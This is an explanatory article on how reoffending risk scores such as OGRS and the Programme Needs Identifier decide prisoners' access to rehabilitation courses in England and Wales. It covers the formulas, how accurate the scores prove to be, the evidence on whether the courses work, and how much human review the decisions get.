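# Offender risk scores that decide access to rehabilitation courses without human review: risks, safeguards and accountability

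## Reoffending scores, rehabilitation courses and the role of the human decision-maker

A reoffending risk score is an estimate, usually a percentage, of the chance that a person will receive a new conviction within a set period. Prison and probation services use these scores to decide, among other things, how closely to supervise someone and who may take a rehabilitation course. Eligibility for a course depends on which side of a threshold a person's score falls. In some systems an official considers the result before it takes effect, but in others this review is absent or nominal, so the formula and threshold alone determine who gets help to stop offending.

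### What a course involves and why places run short

In England and Wales, these courses are formally called accredited programmes. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) provides many of them. Its *Judicial Brochure* (2025), a guide for judges, describes them as psychological interventions that teach decision-making, problem-solving and emotional control. Accreditation means HMPPS has approved the design after advice from an independent panel of academics and practitioners.

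The main current example is Building Choices, which HMPPS has been introducing to replace most of its older courses. The moderate-intensity version has 21 group sessions and five one-to-one meetings. According to HMPPS's *The Next Generation of Accredited Programmes* (2025), a briefing prepared for a police and crime commissioner, the group sessions begin with two introductory ones, followed by six on managing emotions and thinking flexibly, four on handling problems, and six on relationships, including the influence of friends who offend. In the last three, participants plan for the future. The high-intensity version has 46 group sessions and six one-to-one meetings.

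*The Next Generation of Accredited Offending Behaviour Programmes* (Love, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the first trial of Building Choices, in three prisons and two probation regions. The prisons ran three group sessions a week. At that pace, the shorter version takes about seven weeks and the longer one about fifteen. Of the 78 people who started, 53 finished. The evaluation had no comparison group and tracked motivation and skills, not reconvictions, so it does not estimate how much a person loses by missing the course.

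Trained staff are scarce and courses are long, so there are fewer places than people who might use them. Prisoners started 5,456 accredited programmes in the year to March 2025, according to *Prison Education and Accredited Programme Statistics 2024 to 2025*, which was still below the level before the pandemic. Numbers had already been falling for a decade before the pandemic, as the health service took over drug and alcohol courses and HMPPS put its money into fewer, longer and more intensive ones. The shortage is starker in Scotland, where only 43 people completed one eight-month course for sexual offending between April 2020 and March 2024, and another 144 prisoners were waiting for it by July 2024. Scottish Legal News reported the backlog under the headline *Waiting list for sex offender rehab programmes will take 14 years to clear*.

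A shortage of course places can change the risk threshold for getting one. Because probation in England and Wales had built up a backlog of undelivered courses, HMPPS narrowed its eligibility rules from 14 February 2025 so that only higher-risk people would receive a course as part of a new sentence. It described this as a short-term measure. The change did not depend on any new finding about who benefits from a course. In *Programmes*, the probation union Napo protested that many people would get no place and that overworked probation officers would have to fill the gap with online toolkits.

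### Why a low score can rule someone out

Services that have to choose who gets a place on a course mostly follow the risk-need-responsivity (RNR) model, which the psychologists Don Andrews, James Bonta and R.D. Hoge set out in 1990. The risk principle matches the intensity of a course to the person's chance of reoffending. The need principle focuses the course on problems linked to offending, such as drug use or attitudes that favour crime, rather than those with little link to it, such as low self-esteem. Under the responsivity principle, courses should use cognitive-behavioural methods, which train people to notice and change habits of thought, and adapt them to how each person learns.

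Bonta (2023), in *The Risk-Need-Responsivity model*, says that applying the risk principle means giving high levels of service to higher-risk people and "none or minimal services to the lower risk". A prisoner who wants a course and might benefit from it can therefore miss out on a place because his predicted risk of reoffending is too low.

Part of the reason is efficiency. Andrews and Bonta's *Risk-need-responsivity model for offender assessment and rehabilitation* (Public Safety Canada, 2007) reported that treating high-risk people was associated with a reduction in reoffending of about ten percentage points, compared with about three for low-risk people. It also described strong everyday pressure to treat low-risk people instead. They are more cooperative and better motivated, so staff left to themselves tend to fill courses with them. A score is an easy way to counter that tendency.

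The other part is a worry about harm. In a Canadian programme that Bonta and two colleagues evaluated in 2000, the reoffending rates were as follows:

| Group | Minimal or no intensive services | Intensive services |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 15% | 32% |
| High-risk | 51% | 32% |

These striking numbers come from one quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not allocate people at random. The usual effect seems to be smaller. Public Safety Canada's research summary *What To Do With Low Risk Offenders?* found that in most of the studies with bad outcomes for low-risk people, reoffending rose by 5% to 7%, and in one it rose by 17%. The cause is unclear, but a demanding course may disrupt the parts of a low-risk person's life that were keeping him out of trouble. HMPPS also warns in *Offending behaviour programmes and interventions* that courses aimed at the wrong people can sometimes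 increase offending.

As evidence for RNR as a whole, Bonta cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 374 tests, which measured effects as correlations. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds loosely to a gap of ten percentage points in reoffending. The correlation was 0.02 for courses that followed one of the three principles, 0.18 for those that followed two and 0.26 for those that followed all three. Andrews and Bonta put the effect of courses in routine use at about half that of demonstration projects.

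Much of this work comes from the people who devised the model, and outsiders have been less impressed. Fazel and colleagues (2024), in *An updated evidence synthesis on the Risk-Need-Responsivity (RNR) model*, examined 26 existing reviews covering more than 450 studies and judged the support mixed and often of poor quality. McGuire, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Significantly off target*, replied that these conclusions were "not scientifically justified" and misleading. HMPPS lists all four signatories of that reply as members of the panel that advises it on which courses to accredit. The model behind the thresholds is therefore in dispute, and some of its defenders help to run the system built on it, though that does not make them wrong.

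Ryan, an imagined prisoner aged 31, is serving a sentence for burglary. His reoffending score is 47%, and the course he wants requires 50%, a score that is also one of several ways to qualify for Building Choices. The rule treats him as too low-risk. In the Canadian study, low-risk people reoffended at 15% when left largely alone, and high-risk people at 51%. The comparison is rough because definitions and follow-up periods differ between countries, but Ryan looks much more like the high-risk group. The evidence of harm therefore gives little reason to keep him out. A better reason is that the place may do more good for somebody with a score of 60%, though the strength of this argument depends on how many places there are.

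### Statistical scores and structured judgement

Services have two main ways of putting a risk level on someone like Ryan, and the difference affects what an official can contribute.

A statistical (or actuarial) score combines facts about a person using a fixed formula. In the simplest kind, each risk factor present adds a point, and a higher total means a higher risk. Once the facts are recorded, calculating the score requires no further judgement, so two officials with the same facts get the same score.

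The facts are either static or dynamic. A person cannot improve static factors, such as age at first arrest or the number of past convictions. Dynamic factors, such as drug use, employment and the company someone keeps, can change for better or worse. Public Safety Canada's 2007 paper treats reliance on static factors as a serious shortcoming of the older scales, because a person who reforms has almost no way to bring the score down. Such a score can also fail to reflect a change for the worse. If Ryan had started taking drugs after he arrived in prison, his score would still be 47%, because it rests on his age and criminal record.

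In structured professional judgement, a trained member of staff rates the person against a fixed list of factors and then judges their overall risk, typically as low, medium or high. The list stops the assessor from forgetting factors or giving too much weight to the most vivid ones, but the assessor still decides the overall rating. HMPPS uses one such tool, the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment, for domestic abuse. HMPPS's 2025 briefing lists it separately from the statistical scores, although either kind of result can qualify a person for Building Choices.

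The case for statistics rests on many comparisons in which formulas predicted behaviour better than professionals relying on training and experience. The question is still somewhat open, although Andrews and Bonta treated it as settled in 2007. The umbrella review *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending Better than Unstructured Judgment?* found that many of the comparisons carried a high risk of bias, and that the "judgement" in them was often a stand-in, such as a legal or administrative decision, rather than an assessor's actual prediction. It seems fair to conclude that a decent formula predicts better than a hunch on average. This does not mean it predicts better than a careful official who has the score and also has information the formula leaves out.

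Structured judgement requires a person to rate the offender's risk, but the decision based on that rating may be automated. An assessor may record "medium" in a database in March, and a rule may use that entry in September to admit the offender to a course or refuse them, without anyone reviewing the decision.

### Four arrangements

The score can relate to the offender manager, the official responsible for the sentence plan, in four ways. In each case, Ryan scores 47% against a threshold of 50% and has a recent drug problem that his offender manager knows about but the formula does not include.

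1. Advisory score. The offender manager reads the 47% along with everything else in the file and makes up her own mind. She might admit Ryan because of the drugs, or refuse him because she thinks a different course would suit him better. The number is one piece of evidence, and the reasons are hers.
2. Default with override. The 47% means refusal unless she departs from it. She may do so for reasons that the rules recognise, and she has to write them down. She records the drug use, and Ryan gets his place.
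3. Nominal sign-off. The form is the same and the override box is still on it. But she has dozens of cases to clear, her managers query every exception, and nobody at the prison has used the box in living memory. She confirms the refusal without opening the file.
4. Score alone. Software compares 47 with 50 and issues the refusal. The offender manager learns of it when Ryan does, and she has no power to change it.

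The 1990 paper that set out the risk-need-responsivity (RNR) model included a fourth principle, professional override, which Bonta now lists as professional discretion. It allows staff to depart from the model's recommendations, but only for specified reasons. A service that decides by score alone therefore cannot claim the model's full authority. Experts at a roundtable in October 2024 also thought that technology should add to human service in rehabilitation, not replace it. They found mixed evidence on whether data-based risk tools change how offenders behave. The roundtable notes, published in the Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026), are not government policy.

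The second and third arrangements can be identical on paper, since both have a named official, a form and a power to say no. Telling them apart requires a record of how often officials departed from the score, how long they spent on each decision and what information they had. Even a record with no overrides is ambiguous, because staff may have stopped thinking or no case may have deserved an exception. Still, if his offender manager never departs from the score in practice, Ryan is no better off than under the fourth arrangement. A decision is solely automated when no human is meaningfully involved in it, and a signature alone does not count as meaningful involvement.

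The stage at which a human is involved also matters. For community sentences, the Sentencing Council's *Imposition 2025* guideline requires the Probation Service to assess an offender's eligibility and recommend an accredited programme before a court imposes one. Both a probation officer and a judge are therefore involved, but the judge decides after the eligibility check. If a score has already ruled someone out, the judge has no recommendation to consider, so her involvement doesn't help that person.

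Real systems do not always fit neatly into one of the four arrangements, and a single service may use different ones for different courses. Louisiana's TIGER score, which no official can overrule, is a real example of the fourth.

Whether refusing Ryan a place was a good decision depends on whether 47% was an accurate estimate, whether 50% was a sensible threshold, and whether people like his offender manager improve decisions when they intervene. They may not, because if the formula predicts better than she does, each exception she makes could take a place from someone who would have benefited more.

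Even an excellent score leaves open the other question of who is accountable for the decision. If the score is advisory, Ryan can ask his offender manager for her reasons and challenge them. If the score sets a default, he can argue that his case meets one of the listed exceptions. If sign-off is nominal, he can get the name of an official, but that official did not make the decision. If the score alone determines the outcome, the people who picked the data, wrote the formula and set the threshold made the choices that shut him out, probably years earlier and without knowing that he existed.

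## How a reoffending score is calculated and what it measures

In England and Wales, a score like Ryan's 47% comes from the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), which estimates the chance of a proven reoffence within two years. *OGRS 3* (Francis, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009) introduced the third version, which uses only age, gender and criminal history. Anyone with Ryan's police record could work out his score without meeting him. Prisons and probation services also use separate scores for violent, sexual and serious reoffending. Some of these add answers from the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a questionnaire that staff fill in about a person's circumstances, habits and attitudes.

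### From a police record to a percentage

Probation officers calculated the first OGRS in 1996 with pencil, paper and calculator. Ministry of Justice statistician Philip Howard describes the later versions in *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)* (ed. Moore, 2015). A computerised second version followed in 2000. The third, OGRS3, reached probation in 2008 and prisons in 2009. Its developers used data on 79,000 people sentenced or released from prison in 2002.

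OGRS3 has four ingredients:

- the person's gender and age, taking age at release from prison or at the start of a community sentence
- the type of current offence, in one of 20 categories
- the person's stage in the system, such as a first caution, a first conviction or a later conviction
- a measure of how much offending the police have recorded and how quickly it built up.

The last of these is the Copas rate, named after the statistician John Copas. In OGRS3 it is

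R = ln( n / (t + 10) )

where n is the number of sanctions (convictions and cautions, counting the present one), t is the number of years between the first sanction and the present one, and ln is the natural logarithm. More sanctions raise the rate, and spreading the same number over more years lowers it. Because of the logarithm, each extra sanction matters less than the one before. Going from four to five adds 0.22 to R, while going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.05.

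The formula then gives each ingredient a weight and adds them up:

z = constant + weight for age and gender + weight for offence type + weight for stage + (b × R)

Here b is the weight on the Copas rate. The weights come from logistic regression, a statistical method that finds the values that best fit what happened to the people in the original sample. Nobody at the ministry decides how much a burglary should count. Howard's chapter lists all the weights for the fourth version, OGRS4.

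The total, z, can be any number, positive or negative. A last step turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A z of 0 gives 50%, a z of 1 gives 73% and a z of 2 gives 88%.

Dean, another imagined prisoner, has five sanctions over 12 years, so R is ln(5/22), or −1.48. For illustration, suppose b is 1.12 and everything else adds up to 1.86. Then z = 1.86 − 1.66 = 0.20, and his score is 55%.

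Suppose that one of the five convictions on Dean's record belongs to another man with the same name. With four sanctions, R falls to −1.70, z to −0.05 and the score to 49%, so the single wrong entry had moved Dean across a 50% threshold.

The error helps Dean because it gets him onto the course. The opposite error would hurt Ryan, whose 47% corresponds to a z of −0.12. If his record shows four sanctions but should show five, adding the missing one at the same weight would raise his score to 53%, and he would qualify. When a course has a minimum score, a record that omits sanctions can therefore exclude someone who should qualify, and few prisoners would think to report that kind of error.

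The score also depends on dates. If the record wrongly put Dean's first sanction four years earlier, his five sanctions would be spread over 16 years and his score would drop to 50%. Scores can also jump suddenly with age, because OGRS3 sorts people into 11 age groups. According to Howard, practitioners complained that a repeat offender's score could fall abruptly after a new offence because he had moved into an older group. They also found that some scores depended heavily on the exact release date. OGRS4 treats age as a continuous quantity, so a birthday makes only a small difference.

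### What the OASys answers add

Two further scores combine the criminal record with dynamic factors. The first version of the OASys General reoffending Predictor (OGP) covers non-violent offending, and the OASys Violence Predictor (OVP) covers violence, apart from sexual offences. According to *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, the questionnaire sections that feed into these scores include accommodation, employability, drug misuse, thinking and behaviour, temper control, attitudes and psychiatric treatment. Staff answers earn points, which the software adds to the points for static factors to give a score out of 100. A conversion table then gives the matching reoffending rate.

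Unlike OGRS3 scores, these can fall if someone finds work or stops using drugs. But the answers depend on an assessor's judgement, and outsiders cannot easily find out how assessors are meant to make it. Staff completed 476,474 OASys assessments in the year to 12 January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025), a reply to a member of the public. The ministry supplied a blank questionnaire but withheld the manual, saying that people who knew the criteria might shape their answers to get lower scores. If a course refuses people with low scores, someone who did this could be refused a place.

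The Risk of Serious Recidivism score (RSR) is the sum of the probabilities of three types of reoffending: serious non-sexual violence, sexual offending involving contact, and offences involving indecent images of children. The two sexual components apply only to men with a history of sexual offending, so for everyone else the total is usually just the violence component. Serious reoffending is rare, so the scores are low. HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance* tells staff to take note of any RSR above the average of 1.6%. A score of 4% can therefore count as high on the RSR, though it would be very low on OGRS.

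### Versions in use in late 2026

The scores and the questionnaire are both being replaced. OGRS3 was the general score in operational use when the ministry last published a full review of its tools, in 2024. OGRS4 had existed for years by then, but the service had never found the resources to introduce it. The ministry's statisticians were already using OGRS4 to adjust the official reoffending rates for adults, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technical guide to proven reoffending*.

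That gap is now closing. *Managing Workload in England and Wales*, by two senior probation managers (Barrow and Matthews, 2026), includes "OGRS4 generation" in a timeline of changes for 2026. It also describes a new supervision model that gives statistical scores more weight in deciding how closely to supervise each person. RSR is now called CSRP, and the February 2026 revision of an instruction (HMPPS, 2014) requires staff to calculate it inside OASys.

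A digital tool called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS) is due to replace OASys. HMPPS began piloting a prototype in December 2024. In October 2025, a small group of staff in four probation regions were testing it, according to the ministry's answer in Parliament (Richards, 2025, *Administration of Justice*). The first large part, for writing sentence plans, launched nationally in April 2026, according to the UK government's *Prisons and probation*. Staff therefore still produce scores in OASys while its replacement is introduced in stages.

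The version matters for someone like Ryan because OGRS3 and OGRS4 are different formulas with different weights. Two people with identical records could fall on opposite sides of 50% because one was scored before the switch and the other after it. The track record below is mostly for OGRS3.

### How well the scores performed

Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, tested the ministry's tools on 81,258 people who started a community sentence or left prison on licence in the second half of 2018. They calculated each person's scores and checked the Police National Computer for offences committed in the next two years. They ran the check in November 2022, which allowed about two more years for slow cases to get through the courts. Of the whole group, 45% had a proven reoffence of some kind, 28% a violent one and 2% a serious one. Howard, one of the seven authors, developed several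 of the tools, though external reviewers checked the method and the content.

A reoffending score can be judged separately on discrimination, which is how well it ranks people by risk, and calibration, which is how closely its percentages match the reoffending rates later observed. A tool that gave everyone exactly half of their true risk would rank people perfectly but be badly calibrated.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Craik and colleagues used a similar measure, Harrell's C-index, which can also account for people who drop out of the follow-up, for instance because a court jails them for an older offence. They found a C-index of 0.736 for OGRS3,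 which they class as good. This means that in roughly one pair out of four, the person who reoffended had the lower score.

The OASys answers only slightly improved the ranking of people by how likely they were to reoffend at all. Among people with a full OASys assessment, OGRS3 reached 0.711, and the second version of OGP, which draws on the questionnaire but had not come into use, reached 0.717. Knowing about a person's drug use, housing and attitudes is still useful for choosing what help to offer.

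On calibration, OGRS3 was too pessimistic. It predicted that 50.3% would reoffend, and 46.5% did. The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024) breaks this down by score:

| OGRS3 score | People | Average predicted rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24% | 17,567 | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| 25–49% | 19,093 | 37.2% | 32.3% |
| 50–74% | 23,041 | 62.5% | 56.2% |
| 75–89% | 14,909 | 81.7% | 78.9% |
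| 90–100% | 3,260 | 92.3% | 90.4% |

The gaps between scores and actual reoffending rates are widest in the two bands on either side of 50%. People with scores close to 50% probably reoffended at a rate nearer 45%. If the ministry corrected the formula and left the threshold at 50%, more people would fall below it without any change in their behaviour.

Craik and colleagues still class OGRS3 as well calibrated overall, using a convention that allows a fairly large error. They compare the odds of reoffending (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) and treat a difference of less than about a fifth or a quarter as negligible. Under that rule, a tool could predict 50% for a group whose true rate was 44.5% and still count as well calibrated. That margin is reasonable for planning staff numbers across a region, but less reassuring when a difference of three points decides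 whether Ryan gets a place.

The same table shows how a 50% cut-off would sort people, which an AUC cannot. About 36,200 of these people reoffended, and about 8,500 of them, nearly a quarter, had scores below 50%. Of the 41,210 people with scores of 50% or more, about 13,500, or one in three, had no proven reoffence. No cut-off would remove both kinds of error. A lower one would give places to more of the people who go on to reoffend, but also to more people who would not have reoffended anyway.

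Some of the weak spots are more serious:

- OGRS3 takes no account of time spent in the community without offending, although risk falls as those months pass. When Craik and colleagues applied it to everyone on probation on 30 June 2018, many of whom were well into their sentences, it overestimated reoffending by between 13 and 17 points in the bands from 25% to 89%. OGRS4 includes this time, and its largest error across the score bands was about seven points.
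- OVP was accurate on average for people starting a sentence, predicting 36.9% against an actual 36.7%. However, it needs a full OASys assessment, and only 55% of the sample had one. The rest had no score for general violence.
- The score for contact sexual offending predicted a rate of 1.05% among men with a sexual offending history, and the actual rate was 2.16%. Its C-index was 0.676, well below the 0.763 in research published three years earlier. The ministry changed the sexual offending scores in March 2024.

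The first of these problems does not affect prisoners who apply for a course before release, because they have spent no time in the community. It would affect someone on probation who applies a year into their sentence with a score calculated on the first day. Accuracy also differs between groups, including ethnic groups, so some groups bear more of the errors than others.

### Groups, individuals and convictions

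If a score is well calibrated, about 55 of every 100 people who score 55% will have a proven reoffence within two years. The score cannot distinguish those 55 from the other 45. More information can split the group. Some of the 100 will have jobs and stable homes, and a score that includes those facts might give them 45% and the others 60%.

Both sets of figures could be well calibrated, so Ryan can have two different scores without either being wrong. His 47% is more like an insurance premium than a temperature reading, because it depends on a choice about which people to group him with.

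The score also predicts only proven offences. Craik and colleagues counted an offence only if it led to a conviction or an adult caution by the time of their search, which excludes offences that nobody reported or the police never solved. According to a UK Parliament committee document, official reoffending statistics understate true reoffending because the authorities detect and punish only some crime.

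Differences in policing affect both the score and the check of its accuracy. Suppose Ryan and another man commit the same number of burglaries, but Ryan lives where the police make more arrests. He builds up more sanctions, which raises his Copas rate. He is also more likely to be caught if he reoffends, which makes his higher score look accurate. Revalidating the score with the same police records cannot detect the problem, because the difference in arrests distorts both the inputs and the outcome.

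Timing also used to distort scores. Francis, Soothill and Humphreys (2007), in *Development of a reoffending measure using the Police National Computer database*, pointed out that a conviction can come long after the offence. OGRS3 therefore counts from the date of the offence, so court delays no longer make a person appear less likely to reoffend.

The general score also counts shoplifting and a serious assault equally, as one proven reoffence each. Since 45% of the 2018 group reoffended but only 2% did so seriously, a high OGRS score mostly indicates a high chance of less serious crime and is a poor guide to how much harm a course might prevent.

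### Whether the courses reduce reoffending

Even if none of these problems existed and 47% were exactly right for people like Ryan, HMPPS would still not know whether the course would help him. A forecast of reoffending is useful for allocating places only if it is related to how much difference a place would make, and that depends first on whether the courses work.

The best-known English result comes from *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017), which compared 2,562 men who had taken the prison service's main course for sexual offending with 13,219 similar men who had not. Over an average of about eight years, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0% of the others. The prison service withdrew the course in 2017.

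The study matched the two groups on many characteristics but did not assign men at random, so staff may have steered men who worried them more towards treatment for reasons the database did not record. Even so, the study found no sign of a benefit from the course, which was accredited and had run for years, so a man excluded because of his score may have lost nothing.

Randomised trials give a somewhat better picture. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 of them, with 9,443 participants. Treatment reduced the odds of reoffending by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.92), which would lower a 47% chance of reoffending to 39%.

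The result depends heavily on small trials, which are more likely to be published when they find an effect. After removing trials with fewer than 50 people in the treatment group, the researchers got an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.11. Ryan's risk would then fall from 47% to about 44%, and the data would be compatible with no effect. Fazel was one of the researchers and also led the sceptical 2024 review of the RNR model, so the doubts do not come from two independent groups.

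The 2025 evaluation of Building Choices did not track reconvictions, so it cannot show whether the course reduces reoffending. On a fair reading of the evidence, a well-run course probably reduces reoffending by a few percentage points on average, but any given course might have no effect or even cause harm.

### Predicted risk and expected benefit

The benefit of a course to one person is his chance of reoffending without it minus his chance of reoffending with it. OGRS estimates something close to the first probability, but not exactly that, because some of the people in the original sample had taken courses. It contains no information about his chance of reoffending with the course.

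A course may help a person with a high risk of reoffending less than someone with a lower risk. For example, one man's chance of reoffending might be 70% without the course and 68% with it, because his offending follows from an addiction that the course does not treat. Another man's chance might fall from 45% to 35%, because he mostly offends when he loses his temper and the course teaches him to control it. A threshold of 50% would admit the first man and exclude the second, although the course would help the second man more.

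Services can't observe both probabilities for one person, so they have to rely on averages. Whether a course achieves more with higher-risk people, as is usually assumed, depends on how its effect works. The table below compares two simple possibilities. In one, the course multiplies everyone's odds of reoffending by 0.72, the main estimate from Beaudry and colleagues. In the other, it stops one in six of the people who would otherwise reoffend, whatever their starting risk. The figures are illustrative.

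| Risk without the course | Reduction if odds fall by the same ratio | Reduction if one in six reoffenders stops |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 47% | 8.0 points | 7.8 points |
| 60% | 8.1 points | 10.0 points |
| 75% | 6.6 points | 12.5 points |
| 90% | 3.4 points | 15.0 points |

If a course stops one in six would-be reoffenders at every risk level, ranking people by risk is the right way to allocate places. If it instead cuts everyone's odds of reoffending by the same ratio, the benefit peaks near the middle of the risk range and then declines. Ryan, at 47%, would gain almost as much as someone at 60%, and more than twice as much as someone at 90%. Refusing him a place to make room for the man at 90% would then increase the number of crimes.

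The evidence for the risk principle does not easily distinguish between these cases. Andrews and Bonta's figures, a reduction of about ten points for high-risk people and three for low-risk people, fit either case reasonably well. *The Risk Principle in Action* (Lowenkamp, Latessa and Holsinger, 2006), an American analysis of 97 correctional programmes and 13,676 offenders, found that programmes did better when they kept their more intensive services for higher-risk people. That finding also fits either case reasonably well.

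This is probably the best direct support for the principle, and it comes from ordinary programmes rather than showcase projects. But the researchers did not assign people to programmes at random, and a programme that sorts people carefully may also be better run in other ways. Above all, the principle is based on broad comparisons between high and low risk. These support giving few places to people with a 10% or 15% risk of reoffending, but they offer little reason to treat someone at 47% differently from someone at 53%, as a 50% threshold does.

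Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that the purpose of risk scores is a more basic question than their accuracy and bias, which most criticism addresses. They object that a forecast treats a person's future offending as a fixed fact to prepare for. They would rather use the same data and statistical methods to find out what drives people to offend and which interventions change the outcome. On this view, a prison service that has spent two decades refining OGRS, while knowing little about which of its courses work and for whom, has misdirected its effort.

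There are good practical reasons to allocate places by risk. A course can reduce a person's chance of reoffending only to zero, so someone with a 5% chance can benefit by at most five percentage points. Risk scores are also easy to calculate and available for nearly everyone, whereas estimating benefit for different kinds of people needs large randomised trials. Testing whether a course works better for one half of its participants than the other takes roughly four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. All the trials that Beaudry and colleagues found, covering many different treatments, had fewer than 10,000 participants between them. Until much better evidence exists, a service with too few places has to choose participants without good estimates of who would benefit most.

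The reply works well for people with low scores, because a course can't reduce their risk by much. It is much weaker for people with middle scores, whose risk is far higher than any reduction a course is likely to achieve. Ryan's risk is 47%, so it doesn't limit what he could gain from a course that reduces reoffending by eight points.

With a strict threshold, HMPPS could estimate the course's effect on people near it without a randomised trial. People who score 49% and people who score 51% are nearly alike, but the rule offers a place to only one group, so HMPPS could compare the two groups' later reconvictions. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The comparison would have to leave out people who qualify by another route, and it would need large numbers because few people score so close to the threshold. It wouldn't show how the course affects people who score 20% or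 90%, but it would cover the people whose places depend on exactly where HMPPS sets the threshold.

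## How scores decide who gets a course in England and Wales

Building Choices is the main course in England and Wales. A person qualifies on risk by reaching the threshold on any one of several measures, and most people must then pass a separate test of need. Love and colleagues, who evaluated the first trial of the course, describe both tests, and HMPPS's 2025 briefing gives the score bands.

### The risk test and the need test

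Any one of these results is enough to pass the risk test:

| Measure | What it covers | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| OGRS | Any proven reoffence | 50% |
| OVP | Violent reoffending | 30% (medium) |
| Violence component of RSR | Serious non-sexual violence | 1% |
| OSP, contact version | Sexual offences involving contact | Medium |
| OSP, images version | Offences involving indecent images | High |
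| Spousal Assault Risk Assessment | Domestic abuse, as rated by staff | Medium |

Some of these thresholds are much easier to reach than others. A man with no history of sexual offending can qualify on the violence component alone with an RSR score below the average of 1.6%. Ryan, whose OGRS score of 47% is too low for Building Choices, would qualify with a 1% chance of serious violence.

The need test uses the Programme Needs Identifier (PNI), which converts existing OASys answers into scores in four areas: sexual interests, thinking, relationships and self-management. A total of 0 to 2 means low need, and HMPPS directs the person to an "alternative pathway" instead of the course. A total of 3 to 8 means medium or high need, and the person qualifies.

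The one exception is that someone with a medium rating on the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment can join even if their PNI total is low. Love and colleagues explain that the rating indicates needs related to domestic abuse that the PNI may not capture.

For some of the older courses, staff used a longer Programme Needs Assessment to consider a person's needs, strengths and circumstances with a course in mind. With the PNI, the level of need follows from an assessor's answers to the OASys questions, which are given as part of managing the sentence, perhaps long before anyone has thought about a course.

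Some risk information already reaches the accredited programmes service from OASys without anyone retyping it. The Ministry of Justice's *Accredited programmes and OASys*, a technical page last reviewed in February 2026, describes the link that retrieves it. The link does not admit or refuse anyone, but it carries some of the information software would need to do so.

### Moderate or high intensity

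In the trial, people with at least medium risk took the moderate-intensity course (about 58 hours) if their need was medium and the high-intensity course (about 121 hours) if their need was high.

HMPPS has since changed the second rule. The longer course is now for people whose need is high and whose risk is high or very high. Five of the 20 people who started it in the trial were medium risk, so under the new rule they would have missed about 60 hours of work despite their high need.

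The high-intensity course runs only in prisons, so five people on probation who had high need took the shorter course. Love and colleagues note that this continued HMPPS's earlier practice, and that some people on probation would not have enough time left on their sentence to finish the high-intensity course. Still, two people with identical scores can get very different amounts of help depending on whether they are in prison or on probation.

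After a person passes the tests, course staff hold a "What Works for Me" meeting with them, which took between one and four hours in the trial. Staff and the person discuss the person's health, relationships, background and ways of learning, and agree on any changes that would help. The meeting can also reveal a learning disability that calls for the adapted version, Building Choices Plus. Participants liked the meeting because it focused on them as people more than on their risk or offence, and one man with dyslexia said it had put him at ease.

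Some staff were less satisfied because they had only one meeting to get to know someone before choosing a version of the course, whereas the older process had included a clinical interview. Several wanted to bring in prison officers, psychologists or healthcare staff who already knew the person.

The meeting comes after the risk and need tests, so it doesn't help people who fail them. A facilitator might learn in the first half-hour that someone's OASys answers are badly wrong, but she only meets people whose answers qualified them for the course.

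### The first 78 participants

Staff at every trial site who took part in the evaluation viewed the PNI positively, and many said it was quicker than the assessment it replaced. Love and colleagues concluded that the PNI had correctly identified who was eligible. Of the 78 people who started the course, 41 were high risk, 36 were medium risk and one was low risk. Seventy-five met the normal standard for need, and the other three had low need but qualified through their domestic abuse rating.

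According to the main text of the evaluation, the low-risk participant's scores fell from medium to low between referral and the start of the course. An appendix says it was unclear whether the low score was real or a clerical error, and it rates the evidence on correct selection as mixed. Staff let the person start, but if the scores really did fall, software that rechecked them on the first morning would have sent the person home.

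The finding about correct screening covers only people who started a course, and 67 of them came from waiting lists for older courses. It shows that staff followed the rules when they let people in, but not how often the tests turned away someone who should have had a place. The researchers would have needed to follow the people who failed the tests to find that out.

The evaluation also covered a pilot of the PNI in one court, where researchers interviewed 19 court and probation staff. Most thought the process identified the right people efficiently, and they found it simpler to assess suitability for one course than for several. But some described it as a "tick box" exercise that left little room for professional judgement. Others thought the structure was helpful, particularly for less experienced colleagues.

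Both reactions seem reasonable, because a fixed procedure limits both what a skilled assessor can add and the damage an inexperienced one can do. Which effect is larger depends on who does the assessing, and probation officers have become less experienced overall. According to the National Audit Office's *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service*, the share with four years' service or less rose from 28% in March 2021 to 38% in March 2025.

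Some assessors did not know the course well enough to defend it, and doubted that they could explain to a judge how one programme suited people with very different offences. They also said that assessors are less likely to be in court to discuss the course when magistrates decide a sentence, especially if they work remotely. The assessor's recommendation may then add little to the score it is based on.

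### When the OASys answers are out of date

The most common worry about the PNI was the age of the data. HMPPS expects a prison offender manager to update OASys every two years for someone with more than two years left on a fixed-length sentence, and every three years for someone with an indeterminate sentence. It also expects an update before responsibility passes to a manager in the community. Staff and participants told the researchers that some updates were late.

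Even an assessment done on schedule can therefore be nearly two or three years old. Suppose a prisoner has a PNI total of 2 when he arrives. Eighteen months later he has lost contact with his family and keeps getting into fights. The officers on his wing know this, but until someone updates OASys his total stays at 2, which is too low for the course. A prisoner who has sorted out most of his problems can also keep an old total of 5 and take a place that somebody else needs more.

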